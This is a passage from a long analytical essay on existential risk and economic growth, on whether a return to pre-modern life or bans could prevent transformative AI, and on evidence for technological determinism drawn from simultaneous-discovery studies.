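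If the yearly risk of catastrophe stayed at 0.1 per cent, a plateau of 300 years would carry a 26 per cent risk. Governments could lower the yearly risk without inventing anything, by dismantling weapons or watching more closely for new diseases. If they reduced it steadily from 0.1 per cent, halving it every century, the chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 87 per cent. A permanent plateau needs this kind of continual improvement, because any fixed risk, however small, eventually leads to catastrophe.

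### Growing out of danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that technological progress may be the best way to reduce the danger. Their first model assumes that the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. Every level has some risk, and a society that keeps advancing passes through each level once. The total risk from a level is its yearly risk multiplied by the time spent there, so faster progress improves the chance of survival if later levels become safe quickly enough. Otherwise, a catastrophe is certain at any speed. A society that stops at one level stays exposed to its risk forever, so it cannot survive indefinitely, even if it could have survived by continuing to advance.

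This model gives no reason to think that later technologies will be safer. The second adds a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce the danger. Let *A* now stand for the most that technology would allow people to consume, and let *x* be the share of it that they actually consume. The rest goes on safety, whether through spending or through bans on profitable but risky activities. In the version that Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulated,

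yearly risk = *cAx*²

where *c* is a constant. If technology doubles and people consume all they can, the risk doubles. But if people keep their consumption the same, *x* falls to one half and the risk is also halved. New technology is dangerous in itself, yet it makes safety more affordable.

The planner's choices depend on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a parameter called *γ*. When *γ* is above 1, well-being approaches a ceiling as people get richer, so another holiday eventually matters less than staying alive to enjoy the ones they already have. Early on, the planner spends nothing on safety and the danger rises with technology. Later, the planner gives up a growing share of possible consumption for safety, and the danger falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the idea that pollution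 first rises and then falls as countries get richer. In their model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if *γ* is above 1, because otherwise the danger never falls fast enough.

The simulation uses a *γ* of 1.5 and technological growth of 2 per cent a year. In it, the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent today and keeps rising for about another 25 years before it declines, and humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65 per cent. These results are not a forecast, because some of the values were chosen to match the 0.1 per cent figure and to make the curve easy to see.

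The results also imply that a short delay would do little harm. A sudden leap of ten years in technology would raise the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points, and ten years of standing still at today's risk would lower it by a similar amount. In an earlier version of the work, Aschenbrenner, writing alone, warned that even short-term stagnation could "substantially curtail the future of humanity". Someone who cares greatly about all future generations might describe a loss of 0.7 points that way, but if safety improvements made during a pause raised the chance of survival by even one point, they would more than offset the loss.

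Permanently slow growth has much worse consequences in the model. If technology grows in proportion to a power of time rather than exponentially, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula, with the values in their simulation, implies that a society can last forever only if that power is greater than 5. In Jones's model with a constant population and *β* at 3, knowledge eventually grows with the cube root of time, a power of only one third. Together, the two models imply that the danger would fall too slowly for Mill's stationary society to last forever, even if its people kept inventing.

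These results depend on a planner choosing good policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that actual policy may be far from optimal, and that bad enough policy could reverse their conclusion. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the early version, objected that countries that fear being conquered may build dangerous weapons however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the Kuznets curve from appearing. If rivalry is the main obstacle to safety, greater wealth may simply pay for more weapons.

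*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reaches a more cautious conclusion from similar economics. Richer societies tend to give up some growth for a better chance of survival, which suggests safety should count for more than faster growth, other things being equal. Aschenbrenner's case for speeding up is an exception, since he accepts a higher yearly risk in exchange for fewer dangerous years.

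### When stopping is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which faster progress is disastrous. In it, safeguards improve every year independently of the technologies being sped up, so a given level of technology becomes steadily less dangerous. If technology advances slowly, the total risk over all future years is finite and humanity may survive, but if it advances too fast, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. By the same formula, the total is finite when technology stands still. This is the best theoretical case for a permanent plateau, because better treaties, habits and institutions could reduce the danger without new inventions. However, they would have to keep improving indefinitely, and nobody knows whether they can.

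Stopping also looks better if most of the danger is transition risk, which comes from developing new technologies. In a third model, developing each technology is like running an experiment that might go wrong. If experiments are equally dangerous whether they happen together or one after another, speed doesn't change the total risk. Stopping completely still reduces it, because the later experiments never happen. If experiments are more dangerous when they happen close together, slower progress can be safer too.

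With good policy, faster development can be safer even here, because some safeguards protect against several dangers at once. A programme that monitors wastewater for new diseases costs the same whether one laboratory or ten might cause an outbreak. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their model overstates this effect, since some safeguards, such as protective equipment, have to be bought separately for each laboratory.

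The real world has both state risk and transition risk. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may be high. In a passage that the business blog 2PM quotes in *Strategy* (2026), they add that transition risk can limit that rate, but that it stays positive as long as there is any state risk. 2PM goes further than the economists by advising leaders to express caution through steering and never through braking. In their 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner wrote that they were not arguing against regulating risky technologies, and that growth reduces risk in their model largely by bringing severe regulation sooner.

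The length of a halt matters because the risk of staying put accumulates. Suppose a society can either stay where it is, with a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, or go through a transition that has a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and otherwise leads to permanent safety. If waiting does nothing to make the transition safer, a century of waiting is almost as risky as the transition itself, and the society must still go through it or wait longer. A 50-year halt would add about 5 per cent of risk, so it would be worthwhile if people used the time to cut the danger of the transition from 10 per cent to below about 5.4 per cent. If the transition had a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe, the society could wait nearly 700 years before the accumulated risk was as large.

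## Would a return to pre-modern conditions prevent the transformation?

In *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, the sociologist Jacques Ellul argued that modern technology has become a single system. He called it *technique*, meaning every method that people adopt for its efficiency, in offices, armies and schools as much as in factories. Once one method is clearly the most efficient, people have little choice but to adopt it, because those who refuse lose out to those who accept. New techniques also create problems that only further techniques can solve. Cars, for instance, bring traffic, which needs signals, police and planners. Because the parts depend on one another, Ellul denied that a society could keep the good techniques and discard the bad.

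Ellul was a Christian who rejected violence, and he did not propose going back to an earlier age. He wrote in a later foreword that three things could still change the course he described: a general war that destroyed technological society, a decision by enough people to assert their freedom, or an act of God.

Theodore Kaczynski, an American mathematician influenced by Ellul, concluded that only the end of industrial society everywhere would restore human freedom. Between 1978 and 1995 he killed three people and injured 23 with bombs, and he got his essay *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995) published by threatening more attacks. He lived for twenty-five years in a Montana cabin without electricity. The essay *Dark Ecology* quotes him recalling that, as a young man, he despaired of ever escaping civilisation.

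An essay in The Brooklyn Rail (2023) takes a similar view of industry without calling for violence. It argues that solar panels and wind turbines are industrial products too, so building and maintaining them will continue the damage to nature, and that they cannot power industrial production for long. If that is right, industrial society will end whatever anyone decides. But whether solar and wind can supply enough energy depends partly on how much people need, and Millward-Hopkins and colleagues found that a decent life needs far less than rich countries use.

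### Refusing one technology at a time

The Amish seem to do what Ellul thought impossible by deciding about each technology separately. They are a Christian group in North America who travel by horse and buggy but accept many modern goods. Each district, a congregation that usually has 20 to 40 households, makes its own decisions and follows the *Ordnung*, a largely unwritten set of rules. Twice a year, before communion, the ministers review the rules and the baptised members are expected to agree to them.

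When a new device appears, some members may try it while the others watch how it affects family and church life. The district can then allow it, forbid it or limit its use, and the next district may decide differently. Many districts let members ride in cars but not own them, because car owners could live and work far from their neighbours. Some allow a shared telephone in a booth but none in the house, or power from batteries but not from the public grid.

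The Amish population is growing. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that there were 421,200 Amish in 3,285 districts in June 2026, up from about 318,390 people in 2017. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 per cent of the children join the church as young adults. According to the profile, the population doubles about every 20 years, though at the latest annual growth rate (10,245 people in a year), doubling would take about 28. In the past year the Amish founded 43 settlements, and no existing one dissolved.

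But the Amish depend on the society around them. Elizabethtown College says their reasons for founding a settlement include non-farm work and governments, services and an economy that suit their way of life. They sell furniture and food to their neighbours, buy factory-made tools and go to modern hospitals. Other people defend the country and develop the medicines. The Amish also rely on the tolerance of the courts. In 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not force Amish parents to keep their children in school after the eighth grade.

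Ellul could therefore reply that the Amish have found a sheltered place within the system, not a way out of it. Still, their example counts against his strongest claim, since it shows that a community can refuse particular technologies for generations and prosper. It does not show that a whole country could do the same, because a country has no larger society to protect it. Amish decisions also do not slow research elsewhere, and if a company built superintelligence, the Amish would live with the consequences like everyone else.

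### What going back would cost

Pre-modern life without a modern society around it was far more dangerous, especially for children. Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson (2013) found that among hunter-gatherers and in historical populations, roughly a quarter of infants died in their first year and nearly half of all children died before puberty. Today about 4 per cent of children die before 15. World life expectancy was about 30 years in 1800 and is about 73 now. The earlier figure is so low largely because many children died, and many people who survived childhood lived into their fifties or sixties.

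Suppose the world had one billion people again, with 40 births a year per thousand people, a typical rate before industrialisation. If nearly half of the children died, about 19 million would die each year. About 6 million children now die each year, in a world with eight times as many people.

The population would also have to fall by more than seven billion. At the 1 per cent yearly decline in Jones's example, this would take about two centuries, during which people would still need modern farming. A faster return would mean mass death, because billions of people depend on synthetic fertiliser.

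Past collapses may have been less terrible for ordinary people than the usual histories suggest. *The people's history of collapse*, a review of a book by Luke Kemp, explains that most surviving accounts came from the rich, who had the most to lose when an empire fell. Kemp asks what happened to the average person, who might have been glad to see the tax collectors go. But the review also notes that a region growing one crop for trade would be in serious trouble once long-distance trade ended. Almost every region would now face that trouble, because most people no longer farm as they did in the ancient world.

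### Would the survivors rebuild?

The end of industrial society would prevent the transformation only if it were permanent. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that some people would survive but could never rebuild from. Even a disease that killed 95 per cent of the world's population would leave several hundred million people.

A rebuilt civilisation could last, and would then face the same choice between transformation and a plateau as today's. It could also die out, or collapse and start again. Bostrom argues that this cycle could continue forever only if its cause spared some people every time and no civilisation had a realistic chance of overcoming it.

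The familiar explanations of collapse do not seem to imply that every society must collapse. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter thinks that societies solve problems by adding officials, armies and infrastructure until the burden of the extra complexity outweighs its benefits. The geographer Jared Diamond stresses environmental damage such as deforestation and exhausted soil. Both could account for many collapses, but a later society might learn to simplify its government or protect its forests. Over enough attempts, one would probably avoid collapse.

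Resource depletion could keep a cycle of collapse and recovery going for much longer, because each civilisation would leave less for the next. In outline, *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* simulates a society that uses up some of its resources every year and collapses when they run out or a random disaster strikes. After a dormant period, part of the original stock becomes available again. In the scenario called Living with the Land, a low-impact society starts with enough resources for 240 years. After each collapse, it lies dormant for a century, then recovers a tenth of its original resources, which last 24 years. It is active for only about 38 per cent of the simulated thousand years. The simulation cannot show whether survivors would rebuild, because its rules guarantee a recovery after every collapse.

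In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill imagines a catastrophe that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and he thinks the survivors would rebuild industrial civilisation. There would be 80 million of them, about the world's population in 2500 BC, but they would have libraries, tools and machines to copy. Some would probably know how to farm or do engineering. He also points to Hiroshima, whose population recovered within about a decade of the atomic bombing. But the rest of Japan helped to rebuild Hiroshima, and after a worldwide collapse no outsiders could help.

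In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, drafted in 2019 and 2020, Luisa Rodriguez considered a harder case, in which the survivors' descendants go back to hunting and gathering. She expected farming to return fairly easily, because people in several parts of the world had invented it independently once the climate became stable. She was less sure that industry would return. Her best-case guess for a full recovery was 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic guess was 1,000 to 33,000 years.

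Rodriguez then put the chance of recovery at 97 to 99.99 per cent, assuming that only a natural disaster that killed everyone could prevent it. The calculation leaves out the possibility that people survive but never industrialise. When she published the draft more than two years later, she warned that parts of it were probably wrong and that she now thought lasting stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because of climate change. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years.

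### Would there be a second industrial revolution?

Industrialisation began only once and then spread, so nobody knows how likely it was. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, argues that it was improbable, using a model that the physicist Brandon Carter devised to explain the late arrival of intelligent life. Suppose a process needs *k* steps, each so unlikely that it would normally take much longer than the time available. The chance of completing all of them by time *t* is then approximately proportional to

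*t*ᵏ

Naudé thinks industrialisation needed at least six steps, including a large population, enough knowledge, and parents choosing to have fewer but better-educated children. With six steps, doubling the available time makes success about 64 times as likely, as long as the chance of success remains small. So even if industrialisation were very unlikely in any one century, it could become much more likely over many thousands of years.

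Survivors would also have completed some of the steps already. They might lose the large population but keep much of the knowledge. People in the seventeenth century did not know that engines, vaccines or electric motors were possible, whereas survivors could find broken examples everywhere. The number six is also uncertain, because it comes from Naudé's reading of theories about why industrialisation happened. Britain's success changed the rest of the world before anyone could see whether another region would have industrialised on its own.

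Fuel may be a more serious obstacle. The Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* summarises the scientist Lewis Dartnell's argument that smelting metal, making glass and concrete, and producing artificial fertiliser all require great heat. Fossil fuels now supply most of that heat. Dartnell's answer to whether a society could industrialise without them is "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult". He thinks the best hope is to combine wood fuel with renewable energy.

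People disagree about how much usable coal would be left. *Climate Change Longtermism* (2023), companion material to MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, estimates that the world's recoverable fossil fuels contain 1 to 3 trillion tonnes of carbon. That is at least twice as much as people have burned since 1850, but well below the 5 or even 10 trillion tonnes assumed in some earlier research, which makes the most extreme warming less likely. But modern companies can recover coal that survivors with hand tools could not reach. Miners also tend to take the easiest deposits first, so the longer an industrial society lasts, the fewer of these it leaves.

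To address this problem, MacAskill proposed buying a coal mine and leaving the coal in the ground, which would also limit warming. *Should we buy coal mines?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that this would be expensive and often illegal. Leasing the world's largest coal mine, North Antelope Rochelle in the United States, for 20 years without mining it would cost more than $6 billion. The mine produces 66 million tons a year, several times Britain's total output in 1800, so some very large deposits near the surface still exist.

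A commenter on the post estimated how much spare coal would help, guessing that civilisation had a 2 per cent chance of collapsing in the relevant period and that, if it did, industry had a 5 per cent chance of never returning. Doubling the fossil fuels left in the ground might reduce that second risk by a twentieth, which would lower the overall chance of permanent failure by 1 in 20,000. These guesses are rough, but they illustrate a common view among people who have studied the question that less coal would make recovery slower and less certain but probably not impossible.

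### A postponement

If the commenter's estimate is about right, ending industrial society would have only a 5 per cent chance of permanently preventing its return. Extreme warming or a fuel shortage could raise that chance, and nobody can rule out a permanent failure to recover. Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on collapse and recovery for *How Worlds Collapse*, also considers such a failure unlikely. He is more concerned about which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world. Its people might face the same dangerous technologies with worse governments than today's.

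A deliberate return to pre-modern life would be even harder to maintain than one caused by disaster. Every country would have to take part, because any that kept its factories could dominate the others. Countries would then have to enforce the agreement without satellites, fast transport or instant communication. If people on one continent started building steam engines, the rest of the world might not find out for years and would have little means of stopping them. A modern world would be much better equipped to enforce a ban on a single technology.

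Kaczynski himself thought that rebuilding industry would take centuries, but he allowed that society might eventually become industrial again. He wrote that people living 500 or 1,000 years from now would have to deal with that themselves. On Rodriguez's estimates, the delay could be shorter than that or more than thirty times as long. While it lasted, people would live without modern medicine and many of their children would die.

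## Are technologies bound to arrive once they become possible?

If survivors of a worldwide collapse would probably rebuild industry, technology may follow a course that people can delay but cannot change. Barnett and colleagues defend a very strong version of this view. They run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the entire economy, and they end their essay by telling readers that the company is hiring software engineers. They gain if readers accept their conclusion, which is a good reason to examine the premises one at a time.

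### The determinist argument

The argument starts from the fact that inventions depend on one another. People had to learn to grind lenses before they could make telescopes, and to generate electricity before they could light houses with it. Barnett and colleagues call this structure of dependencies a "tech tree", and they think people discover it rather than design it.

Barnett and colleagues claim that an invention soon follows once its prerequisites exist, often from several people working independently. In 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone on the same day that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical device. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both discovered the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI, estimating that enough computing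 power to train GPT-4 became available only around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it.

Societies that had no contact also developed similar technologies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met a civilisation that had developed separately from his own for more than 10,000 years. Yet the Aztecs had irrigated fields, cities laid out on a grid, currency and tax collectors. Barnett and colleagues compare this with the eyes of vertebrates and octopuses, which evolved separately but both work like a camera. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

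Their next premise is that bans fail when a technology offers something irreplaceable. Governments could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and dams also produce electricity. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them. Barnett and colleagues think a ban can only delay a technology that promises quick and overwhelming economic or military gains.

The last step in Barnett and colleagues' argument is that AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that assists them in the long run, and any country that refuses to replace workers this way will fall far behind. A person with a vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a company could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms without anyone present, and they think nearly every job is like this.

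The essay's premises about dependency, simultaneous discovery and convergence are evidence about whether people will learn how to make a technology, while those about bans and competition concern whether anyone can then prevent its use. A reader could accept the essay's whole account of the history of invention and still think that governments can decide how far to automate work.

Even the dependencies between technologies constrain the order of invention less than Barnett and colleagues claim when they say that technologies will arrive in "roughly the same order". Suppose two fields each contain five inventions that must come in sequence, and neither field needs anything from the other. The ten inventions could then arrive in 252 different orders. Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* gives an example from computer security, where nothing requires attack tools to come before defence tools. Drago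 has a commercial interest too, as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is developing AI that works on behalf of individual people.

### Two more modest versions

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) argued more cautiously that technologies follow a fixed sequence. He thought that steam-powered mills had to come after hand mills, hydroelectric plants after steam, and nuclear power after electricity. He noted that people often made the same discovery at the same time, that most inventions were small steps beyond existing ones, and that many scientists would be willing to predict general technological capabilities 25 or even 50 years ahead. Nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to get power from the atom in 1700. He did not consider this evidence proof, because it is easy to look back at any series of events and assume that each one led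 to the next.

He also explained why there should be a sequence. Inventors need both knowledge and industries that can make the parts. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam engine in ancient times, but an engine that could drive a factory needed large, accurately made iron cylinders. James Watt and Matthew Boulton had trouble fitting a piston to its cylinder even in the eighteenth century. Other industries must then adapt their products and methods to the new machine, and this takes capital, which a society accumulates slowly.

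Heilbroner accepted that social conditions influence which inventions people use. Manufacturers in France and Britain tried making goods from interchangeable parts, but the method first took hold in the United States, where the government supported it and expensive labour gave manufacturers more reason to buy machines. He therefore argued for a "soft determinism", in which technology strongly affects how people organise production but does not determine their politics. He was sure that the computer would bring technicians and bureaucrats, but could not say whether they would work under capitalism or communism.

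Heilbroner took his title question from Karl Marx, who wrote that the hand mill produces a society with feudal lords and the steam mill one with industrial capitalists. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie cites research by the historian Marc Bloch that undermines the claim about hand mills. Feudal lords apparently tried to suppress them because dues were easier to collect at a central water mill. In that case, the lords' power influenced the choice of mill at least as much as the mill influenced society.

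Bostrom's technological completion conjecture commits him to even less. He accepts that if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might happen at a different time and place, or inventions might arrive gradually instead. He also accepts that at some points technology could take either of two quite different paths. The conjecture requires only that research in general continues. A worldwide ban on one kind of AI would leave most research running, so under the conjecture people would still eventually acquire the forbidden capability.

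### Counting the discoveries nobody made

Much of the case for determinism depends on simultaneous discovery. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) collected 148 cases in which people had independently invented or discovered the same thing at about the same time. They counted four discoveries of sunspots in 1611, in Italy, Germany, Holland and England (reproduced on the web page *Simultaneous Invention*). In another passage, quoted by the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010), they name six men who claimed to have applied electricity to the railway and ask whether the electric railway was not inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

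In the 1960s, the sociologist Robert Merton thought it was normal for several people to make the same discovery independently, and that discoveries made only once needed a special explanation. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators work on the problem. Governments and companies can influence how many investigators do so, so Merton's claim does not mean that a discovery will arrive whatever they do.

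However long a list of multiple discoveries is, it cannot show that discoveries are inevitable, because nobody can list the ones that people failed to make. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price found a way to estimate them in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He imagined 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. Some apples attract several hands and others attract none. If the average is *m* hands per apple, the chance that exactly *k* hands reach for a particular apple is approximately

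P(*k*) = *m*ᵏe⁻ᵐ / *k*!

The Poisson distribution describes how often independent chance events coincide. If discoveries follow this distribution and each possible one is made once on average in some period, about 37 per cent (1/e) of them are not made at all in that period.

Price compared the model with Merton's collection of 264 multiple discoveries, which happens to match the number the model predicts for 1,000 possible discoveries.

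| Independent discoverers | Predicted, per 1,000 possible discoveries | In Merton's collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | unknown |
| One | 368 | not counted |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five | 3 | 6 |
| Six or more | fewer than 1 | 11 |

The model fits well for discoveries with two, three or four discoverers. It implies that discoveries made once outnumber all the multiples, and that as many possible discoveries were missed as were made once. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton studied larger collections in the 1970s and argued that chance could explain the multiples even if no discovery was inevitable. For 99 per cent of possible discoveries to be made in a period, each would need about 4.6 discoverers on average. About 95 per cent of the discoveries made would then be multiples, far more than anyone has observed.

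But people can keep looking after the period ends. If the missing discoveries stay equally easy to find, the share still missing falls from 37 per cent after one period to 14 per cent after two and less than 1 per cent after five. The Poisson argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that discoveries come soon, but little reason to doubt that they come eventually.

As the bottom row of the table shows, Merton's collection has far more cases with six or more discoverers than the model predicts. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found a similar excess in modern research. They selected 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced earlier work, meaning that later researchers tended to cite the new paper without its predecessors. When several papers displaced the same predecessor, the researchers counted those papers as a multiple discovery. A few of these groups were much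 larger than the Poisson distribution predicts.

Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable, and that funding and collaboration only affect how and when they happen. But citation records cannot include breakthroughs that nobody made. Two papers might also displace the same predecessor by solving different parts of a problem rather than making the same discovery. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) explains that the measure behind their method can also miss simultaneous discoveries if one of the papers cites another.

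The excess of large groups probably means that some problems attract far more people than others. Suppose that half of all possible discoveries attract 1.9 discoverers on average and the other half only 0.1. The average is still one, but 53 per cent of discoveries now go unmade, including 90 per cent of the neglected ones and 15 per cent of the popular ones. Unequal attention leaves more discoveries unmade in total but makes the popular ones much more certain.

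Direct counts suggest that independent discovery is rare in ordinary research. Matt Clancy reviews several in *How common is independent discovery?* In structural biology, about 2.9 per cent of protein structures were worked out by more than one team. A 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists implies that a rival would publish first in about 2.5 per cent of research projects. American patent records give a rate of only 0.02 per cent, even if every dispute over who invented something first is counted as simultaneous invention.

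Clancy uses these rates to estimate what would happen if a scientist gave up a project. If the chance that someone else publishes the idea is 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody will have published it after 20 years is 54 to 67 per cent. For an important idea with a 10 per cent annual chance of being published, that figure falls to 12 per cent. The calculation assumes that the annual chance stays the same, but a missed idea might become easier to find as knowledge around it grows, or harder to find if researchers move on to other subjects.

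Merton argued that counts like these are low because once one scientist publishes, the others usually stop. He thought many discoveries that seem unique would have had several discoverers if the first had been slower. John Hedley Brooke, a historian of science, considers this one of Merton's more plausible arguments, because scientists' concern about being first suggests that someone else is usually close behind. In the 1966 survey, 63 per cent said that a rival had beaten them to a result at least once.

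Wars offer a way to test whether discoveries are inevitable, because they keep news of discoveries from reaching the other side. During the First World War, citations to papers from enemy countries fell by 85 per cent relative to their earlier share. According to research that Clancy describes, the topics scientists studied on the two sides also grew less alike each year, which suggests that the next discoveries were not equally obvious to everyone. The Cold War had similar effects on mathematics. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems.

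Clancy concludes that the main advances in knowledge would happen even without their particular discoverers, but that lesser ones might not. A discovery is most likely to have a second discoverer when people can see in advance that it will be important. That is clearly true of advanced AI, so this evidence favours Barnett and colleagues more than the low average rates do. It gives much less support to the idea that AI had to arrive by its present route or at its present speed. Drago notes that Google chose to publish its paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that donors funded OpenAI without expecting a return. He thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer.

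Barnett and colleagues could accept this, because they allow that people can change when a technology arrives. But if that date can move by decades, their thesis does not imply that any particular technology is coming soon.

### Did isolated societies converge?

Convergence is harder to demonstrate than a list of similar inventions suggests. People in Europe, Asia and North Africa traded goods and ideas for thousands of years, so their inventions were not always independent. The Americas provide a much better comparison, but only one, and the results there differed widely from those in the Old World. By the time Cortés arrived, Old World smiths had been working iron for more than 2,500 years, while the Aztecs had no iron industry. The Incas kept the records of a large empire on knotted cords instead of in writing.

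The wheel is Drago's main counterexample. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys, and the Maya built raised roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, yet nobody used carts. Historians often explain this by the lack of large animals to pull them, but Drago replies that people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows themselves. He also thinks llamas could have pulled carts, but the Incas loaded goods on the animals' backs instead.

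The example is a serious problem for the claim that technologies come into use soon after they become possible. But Mesoamericans may not have overlooked the efficient solution, because a porter or a pack animal may be better than a cart on steep or rough ground. If so, the best technology depends on local conditions, and two societies with the same knowledge may reasonably develop different technologies.

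Drago also cites the Antikythera mechanism, a geared device that Greeks built in about the second century BC to calculate the movements of celestial bodies. Nobody is known to have built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. The Romans made exceptionally durable concrete by a method that later builders lost. Modern concrete serves most of the same purposes, so in this case people regained the capability by another route, as we would expect from Bostrom's conjecture.

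The blog post *technological inevitability* (2008) adds two counterexamples: the water mill in the ancient world, and Betamax, a home video system that lost to VHS. Betamax is a counterexample only to claims about the form a technology will take. People still got video recorders, and most hardly cared which kind of cassette they used.

A determinist can reply that these were all only delays. Mexico City is now full of cars, and modern computers far surpass the Antikythera mechanism. But the Spanish brought wheeled transport to Mexico, so nobody knows whether or when the Aztecs would have developed it. Drago rightly distinguishes the spread of an invention from its discovery, but the distinction matters less in today's connected world, where one successful laboratory could make a technology available everywhere.

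A delay can also be important. If superintelligence took as long to arrive as a successor to the Antikythera mechanism did, humanity would avoid that transformation for about sixty generations, which is longer than most states have existed.

### Could any evidence count against the thesis?

Drago thinks the determinists have made their thesis impossible to refute. Barnett and colleagues write that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once their prerequisites exist, but when they discuss bans, they limit the claim to technologies with quick and overwhelming advantages. Drago objects that they can always say afterwards that a technology's advantages were decisive if it arrived, and that its advantages were not decisive if it didn't.

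This criticism is partly unfair. Barnett and colleagues name two conditions that people could check in advance, the size and speed of the advantage a technology offers and the lack of a substitute. They explain the absence of human cloning by saying that it offers no quick advantage, which follows from the first condition. But to test the thesis, someone would have to list the technologies that meet both conditions and give a deadline for each. Barnett and colleagues set no deadline for full automation, so they can treat any successful ban as a delay that has not ended yet.

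Merton's argument has a similar weakness. If he can count a discovery made by several people as a multiple, and a discovery made by one person as a multiple that would have happened if that person had not made it first, every discovery supports him. The wartime evidence is valuable because it could have shown the two sides continuing to make the same discoveries, which would have supported him, but it largely did not.

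Bostrom's conjecture would be false if research continued but people never developed some feasible capability. No one could confirm this, because people might still develop the capability the following year. That is acceptable in a conjecture about the very distant future, but it makes the conjecture little help in predicting the next few decades.

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit raises a different objection, that humanity's ability to coordinate can change. Barnett and colleagues argue from the failures of particular governments, such as Britain's attempt to stop exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century. Those governments had few ways to monitor what happened abroad and no international body to help them. Their failures are weak evidence about what countries could do together with better inspection methods and stronger institutions.

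Bostrom's broad definition of technology strengthens this objection. It includes institutions and procedures, and his examples include double-entry bookkeeping and *Robert's Rules of Order*, a manual for running meetings. If people eventually obtain every important capability, they should also obtain the ability to detect and prevent a forbidden kind of research, if that is possible. The conjecture would then imply that both the dangerous technology and the means of preventing it will arrive, and much would depend on which came first. Bostrom's warning that enforcement might itself transform society would still apply.

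In 1967, Heilbroner argued that technological determinism was a problem specific to one period in history. Markets and science had released technical change, but the agencies that might guide it were still rudimentary. In earlier societies, change had been too slow to look like an independent force. He expected the problem to last until the public had far more control over technology. On this view, a society may later be able to stop a technology that it can't stop now, even if the technology itself hasn't changed.

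### Rival philosophies of history

Predictions about AI also depend on how people think history works. The political scientists Mark Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, divide the debate between "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Both camps include people who are nearly certain and people who deal in probabilities. Fisher and Severini identify three questions that separate them:

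- whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether anyone could recognise it
- how far ahead people can usefully predict technology
- whether innovation will outrun the bottlenecks that slow it down

On the last question, they describe three possible worlds. If bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations, technology stagnates. If the two keep pace, progress continues steadily. If innovations come faster, each one makes the next easier and progress accelerates. If Amodei's report that AI increasingly helps to build its successors is true, it would be evidence that innovations are outpacing bottlenecks in at least one field.

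The dispute between Ray Kurzweil and Theodore Modis shows why past data may not settle the matter. Kurzweil, an inventor who has long predicted a merger of human and machine intelligence, accepts that progress in each technology follows an S-shaped curve and eventually levels off. But he thinks a new technology then takes over and keeps overall progress exponential. Modis, a forecaster, replies that overall progress may also follow an S-curve and that humanity may be near the middle of it.

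In the usual equation for an S-curve, growth slows in proportion to how much of the available room has been used:

growth rate of *x* = *r*(1 − *x*/*K*)

where *x* is the current level, *K* is the ceiling and *r* is the initial growth rate. When *x* has reached 1 per cent of the ceiling, it is still growing at 99 per cent of its initial rate. Someone with ordinary, imprecise data could not tell this from endless exponential growth.

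Fisher and Severini say that the answers to their three questions cannot be proved scientifically. But people can test forecasts that include numbers and dates. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, but it did not. In 2005 Modis estimated that internet use would level off at around 72 per cent, but about 92 per cent of Americans were online by the time Fisher and Severini wrote. Each man chose his curve because of his view of history.

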